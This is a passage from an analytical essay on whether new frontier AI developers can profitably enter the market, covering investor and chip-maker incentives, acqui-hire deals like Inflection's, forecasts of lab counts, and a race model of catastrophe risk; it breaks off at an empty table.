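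Those people bear most of the losses. Fund managers typically collect a yearly fee of about 2 per cent and a fifth of any profit. The $500 million attempt with a 1 per cent chance of building a $20 billion company loses $300 million on average, but managers whose share depended on that investment alone would make $39 million on average, plus fees. The conflict is usually milder because managers take their fifth from the profits of the whole fund, so a loss on one company reduces what they earn on others. A manager who loses too much will also struggle to raise another fund.

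### Chip makers and cloud companies

Nvidia has invested in River AI and Flapping Airplanes, and AMD, its main competitor in AI chips, has also invested in River AI. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised AMD, describes both companies' stakes in River AI as strategic, meaning the investor hopes to benefit its own business as well as earn a return on the shares. Prime Intellect, a start-up that builds tools for training open models, raised $130 million from investors including the venture arms of Nvidia, Intel and Dell.

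Suppose a chip maker invests $100 million in a newcomer's $500 million attempt, and the newcomer spends $300 million on that company's chips. At a gross margin of 70 per cent, the chip maker earns a gross profit of $210 million on those sales, more than twice its investment. It makes money even if its shares in the newcomer become worthless, because other investors paid for most of the chips.

This calculation counts the whole $210 million as a benefit of investing, which is right only if the chip maker would not have made the sales otherwise. If the newcomer would have bought the same chips anyway, the chip maker's return on the $100 million has to come from the shares. When chips are scarce, as they were in 2026, the chip maker could have sold them to someone else. It then probably gains more from having a wider range of customers than from the sales themselves, since several of the largest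 buyers, including Google and Amazon, design their own chips. AMD has a further reason to invest, because software developers who learn to use its chips are less likely to depend on Nvidia's.

Cloud companies can make a similar calculation. eWeek's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab Lands Billion-Dollar Google Cloud Deal* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines signed a billion-dollar agreement in April 2026 to use Google's cloud. BriefGlance's *London's New AI Titan Seeks Superintelligence on Google Cloud* reports that Ineffable, a London start-up that raised $1.1 billion in its first round, will also run a very large cluster of Nvidia chips on Google's cloud. Much of the money investors give newcomers goes to these suppliers within a few years, whether or not the newcomers ever earn a profit.

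A chip supplier that owns shares in AI start-ups risks losing sales and investment value at the same time. If investors lose interest in AI start-ups, the supplier's shares fall in value just as the start-ups stop buying chips.

### Firms with something to protect

Alphabet and its subsidiaries invested in three of the four companies in the table, although Google already trains frontier models and owns a large stake in Anthropic. Alphabet may be investing as insurance against a newcomer that could damage its existing business.

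A small stake in a start-up is poor insurance for a large company that could lose business to it. Suppose the start-up has a one in a thousand chance of taking $300 billion of value from the large company. The expected loss is $300 million. If the large company owns 5 per cent of the start-up, and the start-up gains everything the large company loses, the stake returns $15 billion, a twentieth of the loss. An early view of the start-up's work and a good relationship with its staff are probably each worth more than this insurance. All four founders of Discovery Loop came from Google, which has paid a great deal once before to get former employees back.

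GV's *Better Wings* argues that there must be "plenty of space for new entrants" because the backers of incumbent laboratories also back Flapping Airplanes. That doesn't quite follow. When a newcomer takes business from an incumbent, an investor in the incumbent loses less if it also owns part of the newcomer, so it may invest in both even if it thinks there is room for only one.

### Governments

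A government may want a domestic developer so that hospitals, ministries and the armed forces don't depend on a foreign supplier. A model some months behind the best can provide that benefit and is much easier to build than a leading one. Suppose a government thinks such a model is worth $2 billion to the country, and that $1 billion buys a 50 per cent chance of getting one, about the success rate of China's six "AI tigers". The expected benefit then equals the cost, even if the project never sells anything. An investor who needed the same project to take customers from OpenAI would consider it hopeless.

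Private investors have begun to use this argument too. Hemant Taneja, the chief executive of General Catalyst, calls River AI's plans "a priority for American resilience", saying that the United States needs to lead in open-weight models. River AI has also raised money from Temasek, an investment company owned by Singapore's government. Neither is good evidence that a government is paying for independence, since General Catalyst is a private firm and Temasek mostly invests for profit.

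### Founders who want influence

Some founders and wealthy backers want to influence how AI affects the world. Babuschkin says AI should be open, freely available and affordable. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. Statements like these also help with recruiting, so they are weak evidence of what a founder would give up. Safe Superintelligence's plan to sell nothing before superintelligence is better evidence.

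The amount a backer is willing to lose shows roughly how much influence is worth to them. If someone knowingly pays $500 million for a 1 per cent chance at a $20 billion company, they accept an average loss of $300 million. The influence that comes with reaching the frontier must therefore be worth at least another $30 billion to them, because a 1 per cent chance of that is worth $300 million.

Beliefs about safety can justify such a figure. A founder who thinks careless developers could cause a catastrophe may see great value in adding a careful one, which could set an example or advise governments. But several founders can reason this way, each confident of being the careful one, and their companies may together speed up the race. Cahn treats the wish to build AGI as a coherent motive separate from profit, while also expecting progress towards it to be extremely valuable economically. The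 two motives are probably hard to separate for many founders, because gaining influence over such a valuable technology is likely to make them very rich too.

### When a larger firm takes the staff

Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, which had all trained their own large models, made their licensing deals within five months of one another in 2024. Each start-up lost its founders and many of its researchers but continued to exist.

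| | Inflection | Adept | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger company | Microsoft (March) | Amazon (June) | Google (August) |
| Earlier funding or value | Raised about $1.5 billion | Raised $414 million | Valued at $1 billion |
| What investors received | 1.1 or 1.5 times their money | Roughly their money back | About 2.5 times the last share price |
| Staff who moved | Most of 70 | About two thirds | The two founders and 30 others, of about 130 |
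| What the start-up did next | AI for businesses | AI agents | Chatbots, using open models |

Microsoft paid Inflection $620 million for the licence and about $30 million to waive its legal rights over the hiring, according to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*. Siegler quotes a report in The Information that investors in the first large round, of $225 million, got back 1.5 times their money, and those in the second, of $1.3 billion, got back 1.1 times. If everyone in both rounds received these amounts, the total was almost $1.8 billion, nearly three times what Microsoft paid.

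The rest, about $1.1 billion, had to come from cash that Inflection had not yet spent. That implies Inflection had spent no more than about $400 million of its investors' money. Microsoft's payment covered that spending and left a profit of roughly $240 million. The investors also kept their shares in what remained of the company. According to om.co, Inflection co-founder Reid Hoffman wrote that all of them would have "a good outcome", but that was largely because the company stopped early.

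Adept's investors did less well, roughly recovering the $414 million they had put in, while the company itself received about $25 million, according to Semafor. Reuters' *FTC seeking details on Amazon deal with AI startup Adept, source says* (2024) notes that Adept had not launched a successful commercial product. Adept explained that training general models as well as building a product would have required it to devote too much attention to fundraising (quoted in AWSInsider, 2024). Adept stopped before making the next payment, which illustrates the objection that reaching the frontier takes a series of them.

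Character.AI's investors made a large profit. Google's deal bought out their shares at $88 each, valuing the company at $2.5 billion, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Founders Rejoin Google in Major Licensing Deal Amid AI Antitrust Concerns* reports that investors had discussed a $5 billion valuation the year before. Google mainly wanted the company's people. Noam Shazeer, one of the founders, co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Fortune (2026) puts the whole deal at $2.7 billion and reports that Shazeer was one of the leaders of Google's Gemini project by January 2026.

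### How much the floor is worth

Deals like these limit an investor's losses, but only if a buyer turns up. Suppose the $500 million attempt again has a 1 per cent chance of success and a prize of $20 billion. If it fails, a larger company might make a deal like Adept's, and investors would get all their money back. If it fails and no deal follows, they get nothing.

| Chance of a deal after failure | Investors' average profit |
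|---|---|
| 0% | −$300 million |
| 30% | −$152 million |
| 61% | About zero |
| 90% | $146 million |

An investor who puts the chance of a deal after failure above 61 per cent can therefore expect a profit from a newcomer with a 99 per cent chance of failing. If the chance of a deal is 90 per cent, deals after failure provide more than two thirds of the money investors get back on average.

The floor lowers the break-even probability much less when the attempt is expensive. If an entrant spends $3.1 billion on research compute and a buyer will still pay only $500 million for the team, even a certain sale lowers that probability only from about 15 to 13 per cent. A buyer pays for staff and what they know, and spending six times as much on computing doesn't make the team six times as large. The floor is therefore most useful to investors who stop before the costly full-scale run.

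The price a buyer will pay for a team is also hard to predict. Microsoft paid at least $9 million for each person on Inflection's staff, while Google paid about $84 million for each person who joined it from Character.AI (both prices include the licence, and Google's includes the shares it bought). Discovery Loop's 43 people would be worth about $400 million at Microsoft's price, a third of what the company raised, or $3.6 billion at Google's, three times what it raised. Its founders are about as well known in the field as Shazeer, but most of its staff are not, and the founders would have to be willing to go back.

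Competition law can block the kind of deal that limits investors' losses when the company being rescued is a stronger competitor. American regulators asked questions about the deals with Inflection and Adept, and Fortune (2025) describes similar scrutiny of Google's deal with Character.AI. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined Microsoft's deal with Inflection and decided that hiring a team with the relevant know-how can count as a merger, even if the buyer acquires nothing else. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* explains that it let the deal stand because Inflection was a weak competitor. Inflection's chatbot Pi was broadly as capable as many rivals but could not keep adding users, and competitors could easily copy its new features. The CMA might not have allowed a similar deal with a newcomer that was taking many customers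 from Microsoft, although such a company would also have needed rescue less.

### Overconfidence

The winner's curse can arise even when investors' estimates are right on average, but overconfidence may also lead them to fund too many newcomers. The best-known experiment on this is *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), by Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo. In each round, 12 to 16 people separately decided whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight firms. The highest-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared about $50, with more going to the higher ranks. Each of the other entrants lost $10, and those who stayed out gained and lost nothing. In a market with room for four, the entrants as a group therefore broke even if nine entered.

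Rank was decided by chance in some rounds and by a quiz of puzzles or general knowledge in others. Participants took the quiz after making all their decisions. When rank depended on skill, more people entered and the entrants' combined profits were lower. The difference was largest in groups who had volunteered knowing that skill would affect their pay, and these groups lost money on average in the skill rounds.

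The participants had also predicted how many others would enter, and they were roughly right. Many seem to have expected the average entrant to lose money but thought they would do better themselves. Collins writes in *Overconfidence* that each volunteer had joined because they thought they were good at quizzes, but didn't allow for the others having joined for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo called this mistake reference group neglect.

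Founders show similar confidence outside laboratory experiments. In a survey of 2,994 entrepreneurs that Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg published in 1988, 81 per cent put their own chance of success at 70 per cent or more, and a third were certain they would succeed. Only 39 per cent thought a business like theirs had a chance that high. But overconfidence may not be the only cause of excess entry. Grieco and Hogarth argue from an experiment that people like bets with unknown odds when they feel competent in the subject. If so, a founder who knows AI well may prefer starting an AI company to a gamble with known odds, even without overestimating the chance of success.

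Unlike the volunteers, professional investors can compare hundreds of start-ups, spread their money, and read about rival funding rounds in the news. But AI investors could still easily misjudge how good the rivals are, which is the mistake in reference group neglect. GV praises Flapping Airplanes for recruiting mathematics olympians and other prodigies. Dean lists informatics olympiad medallists and three winners of a major computing prize among Discovery Loop's staff. Every well-funded laboratory has people like this, because investors and founders select for them. Talent that would stand out in almost any other industry may therefore give a newcomer little advantage over its rivals.

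Investors also wait years to learn whether they were right, and in the meantime a higher valuation can look like proof. Their behaviour alone doesn't show whether they are overconfident, because an investor who overestimates a newcomer's chances may offer the same amount on the same terms as one who expects a larger company to rescue it.

Later work by Moore and colleagues (2007), which Collins also describes, found that too many people entered a market only when it looked easy to compete in. When it looked hard, too few entered, apparently because they considered the difficulties they would face but forgot that their competitors would face them too. Frontier training looks very hard, so overconfidence might lead too many companies to build AI tools and too few to attempt frontier training. The four rounds of 2026 fit this pattern, but the cost of a frontier attempt would explain them equally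 well.

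## Forecasts of how many developers there will be

The argument for entry assumes that companies will pay far more for a training run once they see how valuable a successful one can be. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quantified that assumption in 2020, when the largest public run had cost less than $5 million. Later forecasters have tried to predict the number of developers or models directly, but their forecasts differ enormously, mostly because they disagree about what to count.

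### Cotra's spending forecast

Cotra's report on "biological anchors" estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It used comparisons with the human brain and other biological systems to guess how much computation training would take. It then forecast how fast computing would get cheaper, how fast training methods would improve, and how much a developer would spend on a single run.

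According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra forecast spending by estimating what a company would pay for a whole project if it expected to build transformative AI, and then how much of that would go on computing for the final training run. This gave $1 billion for the most expensive run in 2025, doubling every two years until 2040, when it would reach about $180 billion. Growth would then slow until spending reached 1 per cent of the largest national economy.

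Hadshar compares Cotra's figures with those of superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) in a 2022 tournament. The table also includes later estimates of what the runs cost.

| Year | Cotra (2020) | Superforecasters (2022) | Estimated cost of actual runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $20 million | | $4.6 million (GPT-3) |
| 2021 | $80 million | | |
| 2022 | | | $40–50 million (GPT-4) |
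| 2024 | | $35 million | |
| 2025 | $1 billion | | $390 million (GPT-4.5), $700 million (Grok 4) |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | About $100 million | |

Cotra's early figures look too high, but she expected the most expensive runs to be secret and to cost two to eight times as much as the public ones. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, Hadshar's assessment of the two sets of forecasts, notes that GPT-3's cost could be consistent with Cotra's $20 million figure under that assumption. The estimates for 2025 fall between Cotra's conservative figure of $300 million and her main figure of $1 billion. In 2022 she lowered the probability she gave to a $1 billion run by 2025.

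The superforecasters did much worse than Cotra, although they answered two years later. In the year of their tournament, OpenAI trained GPT-4 for more than they expected anyone to spend by the end of 2024. According to Hadshar, many superforecasters started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier. Cotra got closer by starting from how much success would be worth.

Cotra's forecast supports one premise of the argument for entry, that people with money will act on a large enough prize. It covers how much the biggest spender will put into a single training run, but it doesn't cover how many developers could afford to do the same. One per cent of the American economy is now about $300 billion, and very few organisations could spend that on one run. If Cotra's assumption holds, spending should rise while the number of organisations able to keep up falls.

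According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra came close on the growth of spending but greatly underestimated how quickly training methods would become more efficient. She expected efficiency to improve by about 30 per cent a year, while later data suggest 200 per cent. Over five years, the first rate cuts the cost of training a fixed capability by a factor of about four, and the second by a factor of about 240. Anyone who trusted all of Cotra's numbers in 2020 would therefore have underestimated how many companies could follow a few months behind the leaders.

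### Counting frontier laboratories

In May 2023, Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, asked *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* (dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred, 2023). The median forecast was 5.2 with 27 forecasters and reached 6 in November 2025, with 67. By then, the middle half of the forecast ran from 4.6 to 8.1, according to a companion question, *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (Metaculus, 2023).

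A copy of that companion question on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, makes it clearer what "frontier" meant. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind as the frontier laboratories of April 2023. It also lists Meta, Amazon, the Russian search company Yandex and Hugging Face, which mainly hosts other people's models, as companies that would join them if they increased their training compute about tenfold. Developers therefore seem to have qualified by the size of their training runs rather than the quality of their models.

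It was also fairly easy to pass. The answer to *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* (PeterWildeford, 2023) was yes by 6 September 2023, probably because Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released its model Falcon 180B that day. Falcon had taken perhaps a sixth of GPT-4's compute and was clearly weaker. A similar question, *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), resolved yes in May 2024.

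Six developers is a sensible count for the end of 2025 if "frontier" means having enough chips to train at the largest scale. Five American developers each had the equivalent of more than 600,000 H100s, and a Chinese company or Microsoft could be the sixth. The count would be lower if a developer had to rank first, and probably higher if a training run a tenth the size of the largest were enough.

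### How the definition decides the answer

As of September 2025, the largest known training run was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). If a rule counts every developer whose training compute is within some distance of that figure, a developer must spend a minimum amount to be counted. The table uses the same rental price as before, $2 per chip-hour.

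| Rule | Smallest run that counts | Cost of that run |
|---|---|---|
| As large as Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $700 million |
| Within a factor of 10 | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $70 million |
| Within a factor of 100 | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $7 million |

If the speculative compute estimates are right, GPT-5 exceeds the middle threshold by only about a third, although it was the best model in the world when OpenAI released it, and DeepSeek's R1 would fall below even the lowest threshold. When R1 came out in January 2025, the largest known training run was about 12 times its size. That ratio later rose to about 125, mainly because xAI bought a great many chips.

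The lowest threshold matters because forecasters have used it to define a "leading" laboratory. They usually count any laboratory that has, in the past two years, completed a run within a factor of 100 of the largest. Metaculus' *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024), which asks how many new laboratories will lead within two years of their founding, probably uses a similar definition.

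| | January 2025 | November 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 14 | 33 | 41 |
| 0 or 1 | 44% | 40% | 50% |
| 2 or 3 | 38% | 45% | 33% |
| 4 or more | 18% | 15% | 17% |

The forecasts have stayed close to an even chance that at least two new laboratories will qualify. The rise in "0 or 1" from 40 to 50 per cent is weak evidence of growing doubt about newcomers, because Metaculus had it at 44 per cent in January 2025 and a few new forecasters can easily move a group this small.

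That is surprisingly pessimistic if a $7 million run is enough. At least three companies founded in 2023 (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) would have passed that test within two years. None would have passed if "leading" meant ranking first on Artificial Analysis' index, which took xAI about two and a half years. Forecasters who read "leading" in its everyday sense would give a much lower number than those who apply the factor of 100, and the pooled forecast may mix the two.

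The two-year limit also excludes companies that start slowly. Reflection AI, which former Google DeepMind researcher Misha Laskin co-founded in March 2024, released its first open-weight model in October 2026, seven months after the limit. Safe Superintelligence reached the two-year mark in June 2026 without releasing anything. A forecaster can therefore expect several well-funded newcomers to reach the frontier in the 2030s and still answer "0 or 1".

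### A harder test with a looser idea of "new"

Manifold's question *Will a new lab create a top-performing AI frontier model before 2028?* sets a much higher bar for the model, which must be the best in the world, tie for first or come a clear second. But any developer counts as new unless it belongs to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, xAI, Microsoft or Nvidia. A trader pointed out that the list omitted Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), among others. The question's creator added only Nvidia and then allowed no further changes, so a model from Alibaba, founded in 1999, could still count as a new lab's.

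The Manifold market's estimate rose from 60 per cent in early January 2025 to 75 per cent in February and 90 per cent by April. DeepSeek released R1 during that rise. One trader asked whether R1 already qualified, because it had come first or second on several tests. The market's creator called it a candidate but first wanted evidence that DeepSeek had not simply tuned it to those tests.

Traders also argued about copies, because if Meta gave away the best model, dozens of companies could adjust it slightly and claim a share of first place. The author agreed to exclude such models, which keeps the question closer to counting real entrants. Another trader thought a newcomer would need hundreds of millions of dollars and a strong motive, and suggested that only a national government might have both.

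More than a year and a half later, the case for yes is weaker than the 90 per cent implied. No company outside the United States has led Epoch AI's index since 2023. Moonshot came closest in October 2026, when it ranked second on Artificial Analysis' index, but it lost that place four days later when Artificial Analysis changed its tests.

Manifold's 90 per cent and Metaculus' even odds were compatible because the two questions had different criteria. An old Chinese company with one excellent model could settle the Manifold question without adding to Metaculus' count. A start-up with a large enough training run could add to that count even if its model was too mediocre to settle the Manifold question.

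### Why counts of models are not counts of developers

In spring 2025, two groups published forecasts that seem to predict a crowded frontier. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) expected 45 to 148 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. Epoch AI expected more than 200 by 2030 in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Both groups wanted to help governments, some of which regulate models above a fixed amount of training compute.

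Kumar and Manning start with the total compute used for AI and assume it grows about fourfold a year. They assume that 40 per cent of it goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They then divide this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023, when models within a factor of 10 of the largest used about 90 per cent.

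The method also requires the size of the largest run, which Kumar and Manning set as a share of all training compute. If developers use 10²⁸ FLOP for training in a year and the largest run takes half, at most two developers can train at that size; if it takes 5 per cent, at most twenty can. For 2020 to 2023, Kumar and Manning treat every share from 5 to 50 per cent as equally likely, with a midpoint of about 28 per cent. For later years they favour smaller shares, with a midpoint of about 16 per cent, because they expect more developers to train at the largest scale.

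That change makes room for about six developers at the top instead of three or four. Kumar and Manning therefore assume more entry, so citing their result as evidence for entry would be circular. They cite xAI, Inflection and Mistral as newcomers at the frontier. But Inflection had licensed its technology to Microsoft a year before the paper appeared, and Mistral's best model in the earlier record of attempts only roughly matched the original GPT-4.

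When Kumar and Manning run their method on 2020 to 2023, the actual counts fall within its 90 per cent ranges. The test is weaker than it sounds because they had fitted the method to data from those years.

Epoch AI first estimates the size of the largest training run from the money invested in hardware, the compute each dollar buys and the length of the run. It then estimates how many notable models developers will release each year and how many of those will use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute.

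| Scenario for 2030 | Hardware for the largest run | Models a year near the largest run | Total above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | 528 |

The aggressive scenario would need about 700 gigawatts for training alone, and Epoch AI thinks it is unlikely. The two forecasts agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because Kumar and Manning also use Epoch AI's database of notable models.

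The large totals come mostly from the fixed threshold. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, so by 2030 it would be about 2,000 times as large as in 2025. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which costs roughly $140 million today, would then be cheaper and far below the frontier. The total also grows without new entrants. Five developers that each trained ten such models a year would pass 235 models in less than five years.

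A fixed compute threshold can also exclude the best models while including large, badly trained ones. GPT-5 would not count if the estimate that its training used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP is right.

The number of models close in scale to the largest training run is a more useful figure, and it barely grows. Kumar and Manning expect a median of 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of 10 of the largest run, with a range from about 6 to 35. Fifteen models could come from five developers training three each or from fifteen training one each. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, three such models a year come from only one or two developers. Its report lists forecasting the number of developers as future work.

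### A prediction that investors would stop

In mid-2025, an investment essay on the forum LessWrong made the much bolder claim that the contenders were already set and that no new source of capital was likely to back another credible challenger. Eleven companies had just taken more than a third of American venture funding in half a year. OpenAI was raising $40 billion, while Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence had each raised about $2 billion, which the essay argued probably would not be enough.

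*The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, covers six newcomers and estimates when each will first have a frontier model. It defines a frontier model as one in the top five on a recognised index or, if the company releases nothing, one that independent experts judge to be equally good. The table updates Discovery Loop's funding figure to December 2026.

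| Company | Money raised | Median date for a frontier model | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | About $8 billion | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 |
| Reflection AI | About $4.6 billion | October 2031 | June 2028 to never |
| Thinking Machines | More than $2 billion | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 |
| Ineffable | $1.1 billion | October 2036 | August 2029 to never |
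| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | January 2038 | June 2029 to never |
| AMI Labs | About $1 billion | June 2039 | September 2030 to never |

The six have raised about $18 billion, most of it after the essay appeared. The essay was wrong about money. It considered venture funds, the technology giants and the Gulf states, but the largest single sum came from Nvidia, a supplier. In July 2026 Nvidia put $5 billion into Safe Superintelligence and gave the company priority access to Nvidia's next generation of chips. Britain's Sovereign AI fund bought a stake in Ineffable, which is better evidence of a government funding a domestic developer than any of the funding rounds in the previous section.

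The essay also predicted that a shortage of capital would push Chinese start-ups into "premature irrelevance". It correctly predicted that several would go public to survive, as Z.ai and MiniMax did. But Moonshot is still only about three months behind the leaders.

The essay has been right about frontier models so far, because none of the six companies has produced one. Thinking Machines has come closest. Its model Inkling ranked thirteenth of about a hundred on Artificial Analysis' index when it came out, so the earlier table of eight attempts was wrong to give the company no ranked model, though correcting this doesn't change the strict success rate. The company's best model in November 2026 scored 30.6, while tenth place required 55.3, according to FutureSearch's *Will any Thinking Machines Lab model rank in the top 10*. Reflection AI's Beam 1.0 scored 30.

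It is too early to call the essay's prediction correct. Reflection AI, the oldest of the six, is less than three years old, and even xAI, with far more money, took about two and a half years to rank first. FutureSearch's dates give three of the six a little less than an even chance of having a frontier model by the end of 2030, and the other three about a one in ten chance or slightly more, so one or two of the six would be expected to have one by then.

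FutureSearch's definition may overstate how long a newcomer will take to reach the frontier. Three companies had the top six models in October 2026, so a newcomer could become the fourth-best developer without having a top-five model.

Computing power is a more serious reason for doubt. Thinking Machines has the highest forecast of the six, 0.9 gigawatts at the end of 2028. OpenAI had about twice that at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more with each watt, but OpenAI will have them too. Reflection AI rents its computing power from SpaceX for $150 million a month. At that rate, all the money it has raised would last about two and a half years.

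FutureSearch concludes that the backers of these companies must be betting against superintelligence, because newcomers that need until the 2030s to reach the frontier would get there after OpenAI or Anthropic had built it. Some backers may well think that, but chip suppliers and venture funds can profit whatever they believe about the 2030s. The $18 billion is therefore weak evidence that they expect these companies to ever reach the frontier.

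## Whether newcomers would undo a slowdown by the leading developers

In 2026 several heads of leading AI companies said they would like frontier AI to advance more slowly, at least if their rivals slowed down too. A common reply is that slowing down would be futile because someone else would take their place. Scientific American quotes one such reply to Anthropic's call for the option of a pause: "Elon Musk would never slow down."

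Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Musk and Sam Altman have since responded favourably to Amodei's proposal for a slower pace. Musk also already owns a frontier developer, so if he carried on he would be an existing rival, not a newcomer. A newcomer can undo a slowdown only by pushing AI past the point where the leaders stopped. If that takes two years, the slowdown has still gained two years.

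### The debate over shutting down the laboratories

In late 2023, contributors to the forum LessWrong debated whether OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic should shut down, on the grounds that nobody knew how to make very powerful AI safe. One contributor doubted that others would replace them. The contributor argued that people who believed in artificial general intelligence had founded all three, mostly before investors took the idea seriously, while other companies were only making existing language models bigger. The contributor compared building artificial general intelligence to the Manhattan Project, which needed talent, money, a clear goal and capable leaders all in one place. If the three laboratories closed, thousands of researchers would look for funding at once, just as investors were losing interest. Companies might then take decades longer to build artificial general intelligence.

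Others replied that Meta and Inflection were already trying, that the researchers would start new companies, and that worse-run start-ups had raised billions. One argued that several people usually invent the same thing at almost the same time, as with the telephone, because it becomes possible once the parts exist. On this view, the crucial part for AI is the chip, so someone will train large models as long as Nvidia keeps selling more chips. Both sides agreed that limiting the chip supply would work better than closing laboratories.

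xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot all started in 2023, and investors have since put about $18 billion into six newer companies, which weakens the claim that nobody else was seriously trying. Anthropic's revenue also means that a successor no longer has to persuade investors that frontier models can make money.

The claim that successors would be slower has held up better. Inflection gave up within months of the debate. Of the eight attempts in the earlier table, only xAI's took first place, with about a third of OpenAI's computing power. One contributor pointed out that the break-up of Standard Oil led to new drilling methods, but Standard Oil's successors kept its wells and refineries, while researchers who left a closed laboratory would start without its chips or models.

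### What a newcomer gains and loses

If the leaders slow down, a newcomer's model keeps its customers for longer. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, a model loses market share at a rate proportional to how fast its rivals improve. If rivals improved half as fast, a typical frontier version would lose 75 per cent of its share in a year instead of 94 per cent, and its lifetime revenue would double in a market of constant size. Catching up would also be easier, because the leaders would be improving more slowly while the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls every year.

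But once a newcomer catches up with the leaders, it no longer has a stronger model to distil or a rival's success to show that an approach can work, so it has to make its own advances to pass them. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about China, arguing that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

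A newcomer that follows others might need only about $3.1 billion of research compute (MiniMax's ratio), but one that leads has to explore and would probably need closer to $7.3 billion (OpenAI's ratio). If success is worth $20 billion, the break-even probability rises from 15 per cent for the follower to 36 per cent for the leader. Success would have to be worth about $47 billion to bring the leader's figure down to 15 per cent. A slowdown may well raise the value of success that much, but only if it lasts long enough for the newcomer to benefit.

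### Gan's model of the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up development. Its model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three equally equipped laboratories each choose how much of their computing power to use for making models more capable. A faster laboratory gets its profits sooner and is more likely to win a commercial prize, but speed leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any laboratory would destroy the value of all three.

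Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the hazard before a laboratory will accept it. The hazard here is the monthly risk of catastrophe, added up over the whole period. If one rule sets the pace for everyone, the required reduction is just r, the monthly discount rate, because an equal delay leaves each laboratory's chance of the prize unchanged. A racing laboratory requires

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

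where N is the number of laboratories, κ measures how much a head start improves a laboratory's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term is larger than r because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second is there because a faster laboratory can take the prize from its N − 1 rivals. With three laboratories, r at 0.25 per cent, κ at 7.5 per cent and π at one half, the total is about 8.3 per cent a month, or 33 times what a common rule requires.

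In Gan's model, the racing laboratories use half their computing power for capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they all follow the rule that is best for them as a group, they use 0.06 per cent, take 69 months and face a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe. Such a small share is enough because Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months, so it grows nearly 3,000-fold over 69 months.

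The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the number of companies are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by Lifland and colleagues. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose κ to match. The discount rate and the prize's share are assumptions too. The 69 months is calculated from these inputs and changes with them. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, Gan's formula gives about 48 months.

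In the main version of the model, each laboratory races harder when there are more laboratories, because it has more rivals to take the prize from and its share of the total danger is smaller. The last column shows the results of Gan's formula if each laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of danger.

| Laboratories | Required hazard cut per month | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe | Required cut if danger is fixed per laboratory |
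|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 28 months | 53% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 15 months | 81% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 15 months | 81% | 7.5% |

When the danger per laboratory is held fixed, a fourth competitor makes the others race slightly less hard, because the prize becomes a smaller part of what the industry is worth while each laboratory still bears the same fraction of the danger it creates. But total risk rises in Gan's calculations for up to five laboratories, because more of them could cause a catastrophe.

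Gan sets the number of laboratories in advance, so the model can't predict whether anyone will enter. Each additional laboratory in the model also has as much computing power as the others. A newcomer with a tenth as much would probably worry the leaders less.

### How long the leaders would have to hold back

Gan's formulas can give a rough idea of when a slowdown would let a newcomer overtake the leaders. Suppose the newcomer needs two years to reach the start of Gan's period, and then has a tenth of the computing power that each leader had when it started. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of the computing used for it, so a tenth of the computing gives about a third of the speed. The newcomer's computing power also grows, so the newcomer would need 33 months to get through the period and would finish 57 months after the leaders began. In the model, each year's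 head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

| What the three leaders do | Leaders finish after | Newcomer finishes after | Newcomer's chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
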